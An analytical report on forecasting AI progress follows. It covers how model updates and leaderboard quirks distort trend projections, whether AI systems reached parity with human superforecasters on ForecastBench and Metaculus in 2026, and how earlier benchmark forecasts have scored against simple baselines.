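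As effort settings rise, a trend based on each model's best result counts the gains from extra computation per answer as model progress. Improving harnesses cause the same problem.

### What a new checkpoint does to a projected date

A forecaster who learns of a new checkpoint can put it into a trend in several ways. The simplest is to treat it as a *new entrant*, with its own ability and its own date. Another is to let the ability of model $m$ drift at a steady rate $\mu$ after its release at $t_m$:

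$$\theta_m(t)=\theta_m(t_m)+\mu(t-t_m)+\text{noise}.$$

The forecaster can also *pool* the versions, giving the model one typical ability $\theta_m$ and each version $v$ a deviation from it:

$$\theta_{m,v}=\theta_m+\delta_v.$$

Take an invented benchmark on which model A scored 30% in month 0, B scored 42% in month 6 and C scored 54% in month 12. In month 15, testers run a new checkpoint of C and get 62%. The forecaster wants to know when the score will reach 70%. A straight line is good enough in this range, and the table gives the projected month for each treatment:

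| Treatment of C | Scores used for C | Month in which 70% is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new checkpoint | 54% in month 12 | 20.0 |
| New entrant | 54% in month 12, 62% in month 15 | 19.2 |
| Drift continues at C's own rate | 8 points gained in 3 months | 18.0 |
| Pool the versions at the release date | 58% in month 12 | 17.4 |
| Overwrite the old score | 62% in month 12 | 15.5 |

One retest can therefore move the projected date by up to four and a half months. The last row shows an error that is easy to make with a chart that plots models by release date. If someone updates C's score but not its date, three months of later work appear to have happened by month 12, and the line becomes too steep.

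Treating the checkpoint as a new entrant is usually best when the company has trained the model further and the date is known. Modeling drift suits a product that its provider updates often and without announcements, but here the drift estimate depends on two scores and on C continuing to improve at the same pace. It also doesn't account for model D.

Pooling makes sense when much of the difference between versions may be noise. How far to pull the two scores together depends on the size of the measurement error. If the standard error of each score is $s$ and real version effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the forecaster keeps this share of each version's distance from the average:

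$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

With $s=\tau=5$ points, C's two scores become 56% and 60%. If the forecaster leaves them at months 12 and 15, the projected date is month 19.4, almost the same as for the new entrant. In this example, the date assigned to each version matters more than the amount of pooling.

Pooling matters much more for Mythos Preview, because a success rate from ten attempts has a standard error of about 15 points. If checkpoints of one model typically differ by 10 points, $w$ is about 0.3, and pooling moves the estimates for the two checkpoints from 30% and 60% to roughly 40% and 50%.

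### Votes from before and after an update

On a preference leaderboard, a silent update mixes votes about two different models. Suppose a model had a true rating of $R_1$ for its first $n_1$ votes and $R_2$ for the next $n_2$. If it met similar opponents throughout and the change was small, the fitted rating is approximately the average weighted by votes:

$$\hat R\approx\frac{n_1R_1+n_2R_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

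If an update raises a model's true rating from 1,490 to 1,520 after 30,000 votes, the table will show about 1,498 after another 10,000 votes. The true rating is then far outside the published margin, which is around 4 points at 40,000 votes. Another 140,000 votes would bring the published rating within 5 points of the true one. In the meantime, the published rating keeps rising although the model no longer changes, and a forecaster could mistake the rise for continuing improvement.

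The update also affects opponents' ratings. Models compared with the stronger version lose more often than its single fitted rating predicts, which lowers their own ratings slightly. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public, so even a correct rating may not apply to the public version.

If the operator knows the date of the update, it can start a new entry. This removes the bias but discards the old votes, which in the example would widen the margin from 4 points to about 7. For a change of less than about 4 points, the combined rating would be more accurate on average, so a separate entry is worthwhile mainly after larger changes.

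#### Changing judges

A model can also appear to get worse because people expect more of it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose when the researchers followed the same voters over time. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

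Comparative ratings are therefore better evidence of a silent update than complaints or approval scores, but they can also shift when neither model has changed. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner, and the operator counts "both are bad" as a tie. If "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, the rating gap would shrink from 59 points to 54, ignoring other ties.

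### Naming and checking the version

Dated identifiers are the easiest safeguard. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. On Arena's web development table in October 2026, "qwen3.8-max-0902" and "qwen3.8-max" had separate entries two points apart. The undated name doesn't show which version people voted on.

A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that its filters and servers will stay the same or that the model will remain available. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. In both cases where the notice could be checked, the provider gave less than it promised. A question that runs for a year can therefore outlast the exact version it names. Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response, so testers can see a change without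 guessing from the answers.

Testers can also rerun a fixed set of tasks at intervals, ideally on several different days. An open-weight model on the tester's own computers can serve as a control. If $m$ is the hosted model and $c$ the control, the estimated change is

$$\Delta=(Y_m^{\text{after}}-Y_m^{\text{before}})-(Y_c^{\text{after}}-Y_c^{\text{before}}).$$

If the hosted model gains 6 points and a fixed control model gains 4, changes in the judge or the testing software probably account for most of the hosted model's increase. Fixed models worked well as controls in the Arena data. When Chen and colleagues used them to correct for harsher judging, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

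Control runs need many tasks to detect a change in the model. With 500 tasks and scores near 50%, a change must be about 9 points or more for two independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing results task by task can reveal smaller changes, because many tasks are consistently easy or hard for a given model. Running a cheap detector daily and repeating the full benchmark after each alarm is probably a better use of money than running small benchmarks frequently.

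A resolution rule for a particular model should specify the version and effort setting, whether previews count, whether the model must be publicly available, and what happens if the provider suspends it or redirects requests to another model. Kalshi's contract on the LiveBench coding table uses the table as it stands at 10 am Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions, but forecasters still have to allow for changes to the models before then.

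Questions about companies avoid most of these problems. A Kalshi market described in Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026) had contracts for whole product lines such as Claude and ChatGPT, so traders didn't have to agree whether a new checkpoint was the same model.

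## Projecting when AI would match expert human forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which tests how well people and machines predict events, projected that AI models would match the best human forecasters in November 2026. That month has passed, so we can compare the projection with what happened.

The human standard comes from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

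### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

FRI releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks for its benchmark, ForecastBench. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from public statistics, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are *market questions* from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Both halves count equally toward the overall score.

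The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome:

$$B=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j-o_j)^2.$$

Here $p_j$ is the forecast probability for question $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Raw Brier scores are unfair if forecasters answer different questions, because some questions are easier. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, $\gamma_j$, from the squared error. For a market question, $\gamma_j$ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. For dataset questions, which have no price, FRI splits each squared error into a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise:

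$$(p_{ij}-o_j)^2=a_i+\gamma_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

A question counts as hard if forecasters do worse on it than they usually do. Two forecasters who answered none of the same questions can still be compared through other forecasters who share questions with each of them, much as two versions of a benchmark can be compared through models tested on both.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, while the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. A forecaster who scored 0.0700 on questions where the market scored 0.0750 would have a better raw score but a worse adjusted one, −0.0050. Before publishing the adjusted scores, FRI adds a constant to bring them back to the usual Brier range.

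### From a gap to a date

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives

$$\frac{0.101-0.081}{0.016}=1.25\text{ years}.$$

GPT-4.5's score belongs to February 2025, when the model came out, so the 15 months start then and end in May 2026. Counting from October 2025, when FRI published the figures, would give January 2027.

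FRI's date, November 2026, lies between the two because it comes from a line fitted to several models. To reach 0.081 in November 2026, the line must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was 0.008 better than that, which put it half a year ahead of the trend. A forecaster who starts from the best model assumes this lead will last, while one who uses the fitted line assumes it won't.

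The 95% interval for the date ran from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that such intervals cover uncertainty in the fitted line but not the chance that progress stops being linear. The date also depends on the scale. The institute now publishes a *Brier Index*, $100(1-\sqrt B)$, where $B$ is the Brier score and a higher index is better. A line from GPT-4 (Brier score 0.131, March 2023) through GPT-4.5 (February 2025) reaches the superforecasters' score in May 2026 when drawn in Brier points and in July 2026 when drawn in index points.

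FRI also projected each half of the test separately, which gave June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, even though the overall score is an average of the two halves, because different models led on each half. OpenAI's o3 was the best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, while the best overall score has to come from a single model.

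*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a January 2026 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected the same month, November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, run in October 2025, had scored 0.102, 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a year earlier. At that rate, the remaining gap of 0.017 would close a little over a year after October 2025.

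The smaller gap is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The best AI score had gone from 0.101 to 0.102, while the superforecasters' score had apparently worsened from 0.081 to about 0.085. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score can change because FRI re-estimates the scale as questions resolve.

#### Other forecasts of the same milestone

Other people expected a longer wait. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, though the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. FRI also asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The results came out in February 2026, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports these medians:

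| Group | Median date |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2033 |

Even the earliest median was more than a year later than the date projected from the trend. Some superforecasters expected AI to win early because of how the test works, but did not think this would mean much. Another superforecaster thought the last improvements would be very hard, since they require a model to be confident only when it should be.

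### The July 2026 result

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and could not reject it for four systems. The p-values were 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

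But if the scores are noisy, a somewhat weaker system can also pass this test, so a system that is catching up becomes indistinguishable from the superforecasters before it matches them. Lightning Rod, a company with its own entries on the leaderboard, reported that the superforecasters still ranked first overall on 6 July.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above them on market questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

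The systems that reached parity also differed from those used for the projection. FRI based its October 2025 trend on models it ran itself with simple prompts and no access to news. It then opened the leaderboard to outside teams. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good harness gives about the same gain as nine months of model progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. On those estimates, models without special harnesses would reach the July level between January and April 2027. That is slightly later than the trend implied but well within its interval.

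### Objections to the parity claim

#### The human scores date from 2024

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

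The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. However, the baseline favours the humans in one respect, because it uses the median of all their forecasts. A commenter on FRI's October post pointed out that the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than one of its members. This advantage matters less against Cassi's system than against a single model, because Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

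#### The humans and the machines share no questions

The latest systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

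On market questions, the adjustment favors forecasters who happen to get more questions where the market is uncertain. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on these. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their score by only 0.0006, much too little to explain the result.

The published index can mislead when readers compare dates. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August without any change in their forecasts. If $a$ is their adjusted score and $C$ the average difficulty of the market questions, the index is

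$$100\left(1-\sqrt{a+C}\right).$$

The human forecasters' $a$ stayed at −0.0173, while $C$ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool of questions became harder. A trend fitted to the published index would make this rise in $C$ look like a decline in human skill.

#### With many entrants, one will pass by chance

One panellist in FRI's survey argued that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. The same selection effect can inflate the top rating on the Text Arena. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of ranking too high, at least one would do so 64% of the time.

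By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 entries on at least 50 resolved market questions each. Dominus compared each entry with the market price and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, but chance alone would produce about two such results.

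Dominus replies that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is only partly convincing for Cassi's system, because FRI had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the results on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's *preliminary leaderboard*, which covers only those questions. A single lucky entry couldn't produce that result, although the submissions weren't all independent, since the top three came from one company, Torchcast.

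#### Early leads can disappear

An entry appears on the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, when at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, but joins the main one only after 50 days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led the main leaderboard in April 2026, scoring 80.3 on market questions to the nearest AI's 75.8. Some people had taken the preliminary results as a sign of parity, but AI had matched superforecasters only on the dataset questions, not on the full test.

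Scores can also change after 50 days. FRI's stability analysis, as Dominus summarises it, found that only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stayed in the top quarter. Some of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered are still open after two years. The questions that resolve first are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, which may suit AI systems better.

FRI replies that its early dataset rankings have proved fairly stable. On market questions, Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June and was still ahead in August, 76.6 to 75.6. Its lead is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals for the two adjusted scores (−0.0403 to −0.0055 and −0.0354 to −0.0016) almost coincide.

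#### Models can copy market prices

On the main leaderboard, forecasters see each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model, but that score was weak evidence of its ability to forecast.

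Copying market prices also makes a trend unreliable. A model can improve quickly while it learns to use the price, but copying can't make it more accurate than the price. On a separate leaderboard without market prices, models improved by 0.036 a year on market questions, more than twice the 0.015 a year with prices.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged:

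| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date, unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

FRI's models would have scored higher if they had copied the price exactly. Cassi's system does better than either price, so copying alone can't explain its score. When its forecast differs sharply from the market's, though, a model reviews the disagreement and may adjust the forecast. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

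Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions as further evidence that AI depends on markets. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test covers only one kind of question, which traders follow unusually closely.

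### Bots and professionals on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people more directly. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals could discuss their forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. This design avoids most of the problems with ForecastBench.

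For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, the *head-to-head score* is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}.$$

Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. An average of −20 on such questions means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. The results so far come from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

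| Tournament | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an approximation based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the gap. The summer result is therefore compatible with a moderate lead for either side. The change since spring isn't significant either (p = 0.784).

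A straight line through the first four scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter and would have predicted about −30 for early 2026, with the bots further behind than ever. The actual score was −1.25. Allowing for noise in the four scores widens the prediction to between about −50 and −10, which still excludes the actual score.

The first four data points didn't justify a firm trend in either direction. Their intervals were about 20 points wide, and a flat line fits them nearly as well as a falling one. Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging" in mid-2025.

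The systems also changed before the next comparison. The ten most successful independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey in spring 2026 all used GPT-5.2 or a later model, none of which existed in mid-2025. Harnesses improved too. Metaculus's best bot with a simple prompt ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but its best in spring 2026 ranked 18th of 173.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Using more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 summer entries scored −12.08, far below the best ten bots.

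In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Astral Codex Ten treats the Cup and ForecastBench together as evidence that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, though the summer comparison with the professionals is better evidence that AI equals top humans than that it beats them.

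### Whether the projection was right

| Definition of parity | Projected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI matches superforecasters on dataset questions | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Best AI matches superforecasters on market questions | March 2026, later August 2026 | late June 2026 |
| Best AI matches superforecasters' overall score | November 2026 | superforecasters still first in early July |
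| No statistically significant overall gap | none | by mid-July 2026 |
| AI matches Metaculus's professionals | mid-2027 | no significant gap since spring 2026 |

The mid-2027 date comes from Metaculus (2026), which based its trend on models run with a standard prompt. The bots that nearly matched the professionals had much better harnesses, so their result doesn't show that this projection was too late.

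FRI's projection of parity on ForecastBench was roughly right. The dates for the two question types were one to three months off. By July, the overall gap was too small to detect, four months before the projected crossing and well within both intervals. But an interval of about two years allows for considerable error, and the improved harnesses may have made up for slower progress in the models.

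The panel's median dates look too late if AI only has to match superforecasters. They may prove reasonable if it has to be demonstrably better, which neither ForecastBench nor the professional comparison has shown it to be.

FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result had appeared by 4 December. The new forecasts would replace the 2024 human baseline and could put humans ahead of AI again, especially if superforecasters now forecast better with AI's help. Bastani and colleagues had listed that possibility among the reasons their projected date might be wrong.

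## How past forecasts have turned out

The parity projection for ForecastBench was roughly right, but a single forecast can be right by luck. Judging a forecasting record requires scoring many forecasts with known outcomes and comparing the scores with those of a simple baseline. The comparison matters because a 10-point miss is impressive if the baseline missed by 40 points but poor if it missed by 5.

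### Scores and simple rivals

For a *number*, such as a benchmark score, the simplest measure is the distance between the forecast $\hat y$ and the outcome $y$. Comparing it with the error of a rival forecast $r$ gives a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{|r-y|}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that is only as accurate as the baseline forecast has a skill of 0. The easiest baseline to beat is *no change*, which predicts that today's record will stand. A straight line through past scores is usually harder to beat.

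An 80% interval should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, but a forecaster could capture every outcome by giving an interval from 0 to 100%. The *interval score*, where lower is better, is therefore the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 50% to 70% scores 20 if the outcome is 60% and 140 if it is 82%. An interval from 40% to 90% scores 50 in both cases.

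A *date* is harder to score because the milestone may still lie ahead. If $P(t)$ is the forecast probability that it happens by time $t$, and $o(t)$ is 0 before it happens and 1 afterwards, the score is

$$\int\big(P(t)-o(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

For a forecaster who names one date with complete certainty, this score is the time between that date and the actual one. The part of the score that covers dates up to today is already known, so if a milestone hasn't happened yet, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance of happening by last June has been losing points since then.

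For forecasts of which candidate will win, the Brier score is summed over all the candidates, $\sum_k(p_k-o_k)^2$, and runs from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open's January forecast for the Text Arena gave Google a 41% chance. If Google's win in November stands, that forecast scores 0.44, while one giving all six answers equal chances would score 0.83.

The rival here is *the current leader stays*. Google led in both January and November, so this rule would have scored a perfect 0, although it would have scored 2 on a question about any month-end from February to September. Its record depends on how far ahead it looks. These counts use DeFi Rate's list of winning companies at each month-end from August 2025 to October 2026:

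| Months ahead | Leader was first again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 times |
| 3 | 8 of 12 times |
| 6 | 2 of 9 times |

The periods overlap and include only two changes of leader, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the rule is hard to beat over a few weeks but easy to beat over half a year.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The table gives the median forecasts and the outcomes Epoch AI reported. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and a score of 1 matches that of a strong reference solution.

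| Benchmark | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. The median forecast was also more accurate than a trend line on the two tests with enough earlier scores to draw one. The OSWorld record was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% when the survey opened. A straight line through those scores reaches about 45% at the end of 2025, and a logistic curve reaches 58%. On RE-Bench, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart scored 0.39 and 0.61, and a straight line through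 those scores reaches about 1.4 by the same date.

#### Baselines that moved

The respondents didn't all start from the same scores, because the SWE-bench Verified record rose from 55% to 62% in December, while the survey was open. OpenAI also announced 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded that result because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. The median forecast's skill is 0.62 with a baseline of 62%, but only 0.23 with a baseline of 71.7%.

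On Cybench, the survey told respondents that the record was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, but the organisers didn't know. Anyone who added an expected gain to the stated baseline therefore started 10 points too low, which is half the median forecast's error.

The FrontierMath forecast was the most accurate in the table, partly by luck. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24% partway through the survey. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland counts 138 scored respondents from before the announcement and 275 from after. Their combined median was within a point of the outcome because the two errors offset each other.

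The later respondents had overreacted to one result, the 24% reported by OpenAI. Epoch AI's own runs of o3 reached at most 18.7%. Epoch AI also measured the year-end score of 40.7%, so the change from 24% understates the year's progress.

#### Outcomes that are less certain than they look

Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 is its average on five of the seven tasks. The full score would be 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no RE-Bench result, and either might have scored higher.

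OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and kept editing the instructions afterward. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web pages. The baseline and the outcome therefore come from rather different tests. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

#### The intervals

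Between 127 and 149 respondents per benchmark also gave a valid 80% interval. The share of these intervals that contained the outcome was 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 76% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The OSWorld share may still be based on the earlier outcome. The average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated intervals.

That average is weaker evidence of good calibration than several hundred intervals would normally provide, because the survey covered only five benchmark results. Everyone who answered the Cybench question, for example, was forecasting the same outcome, so one surprising model could have made most of their intervals miss together.

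#### Who answered

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their one-year benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this to happen later (p = 0.39).

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third overall, even though she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three AI Futures Project staff members who disclosed their names came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was fastest relative to the median forecast. One did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench. They had overestimated progress on both.

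The written explanations suggest why the median forecasts missed. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at breaking into systems attracts scrutiny. Others cited no trend and argued only that the tasks were hard. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents correctly argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but they left out the slowdown near the top.

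### A formula on the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues used their two-step method to forecast three of these benchmarks for January 2026. They assumed strong elicitation for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and weak elicitation for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Formula | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

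The formula and the survey made nearly the same errors on the first two tests. Both were 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. Their agreement in early 2025 could have given a forecaster false confidence.

The RE-Bench comparison is biased against the formula because it judges a forecast that assumes weak elicitation by the best reported score. On the five tasks that count, Gemini 3 Pro passed a score of 1 about a year before the formula's projected date of December 2026. The actual date is still inside the 95% interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so it was likely to contain the result.

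Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that compute for longer before answering. That fits the results on Cybench and RE-Bench, where the forecasts were too low. But it makes the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which was too high, more puzzling, since reasoning models were supposed to be especially good at such tasks. Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain part of the error, as OpenAI later found many of them.

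### The earlier record

Older forecasts missed by much more. In August 2021, forecasters recruited for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted the record scores on AI benchmarks for June 2022. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the record reached 67.5%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7%, and the record reached 50.3%. The best MATH score had been about 7%, so their error was only 13% smaller than if they had predicted no change.

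In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Both groups underestimated progress on all three, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls. The institute's September 2025 paper on the tournament gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI reached:

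| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20% | 44% |

An event given a 9% chance can happen even when the forecast is sound. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 700 chance of all three. But the same burst of progress raised all three scores. If the results always rose and fell together, the chance would be about 7%, which is still low but not strong evidence that the forecasts were bad.

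### The expert panel

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The question counts the best score on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so this result already matched the median forecast for 2030.

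The forecast did miss, but the small problem set makes the miss look larger than it was. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that AI systems had solved. A score of 5 out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and a forecasting question that resolves to the best score across several small problem sets will tend to resolve high.

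The panel's next benchmark forecast also started too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

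The simple rival here is METR's own exponential. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, and assuming that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, it gives these values for 31 December:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (fitted since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about 216 days, slower than any of METR's fits. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the slowest of METR's rates. The experts were forecasting a slowdown, perhaps for good reasons, but no sign of one had yet appeared in the measured horizons.

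### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions about scores resolve at the end of December. Cotra published her forecasts separately. Her medians were 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon.

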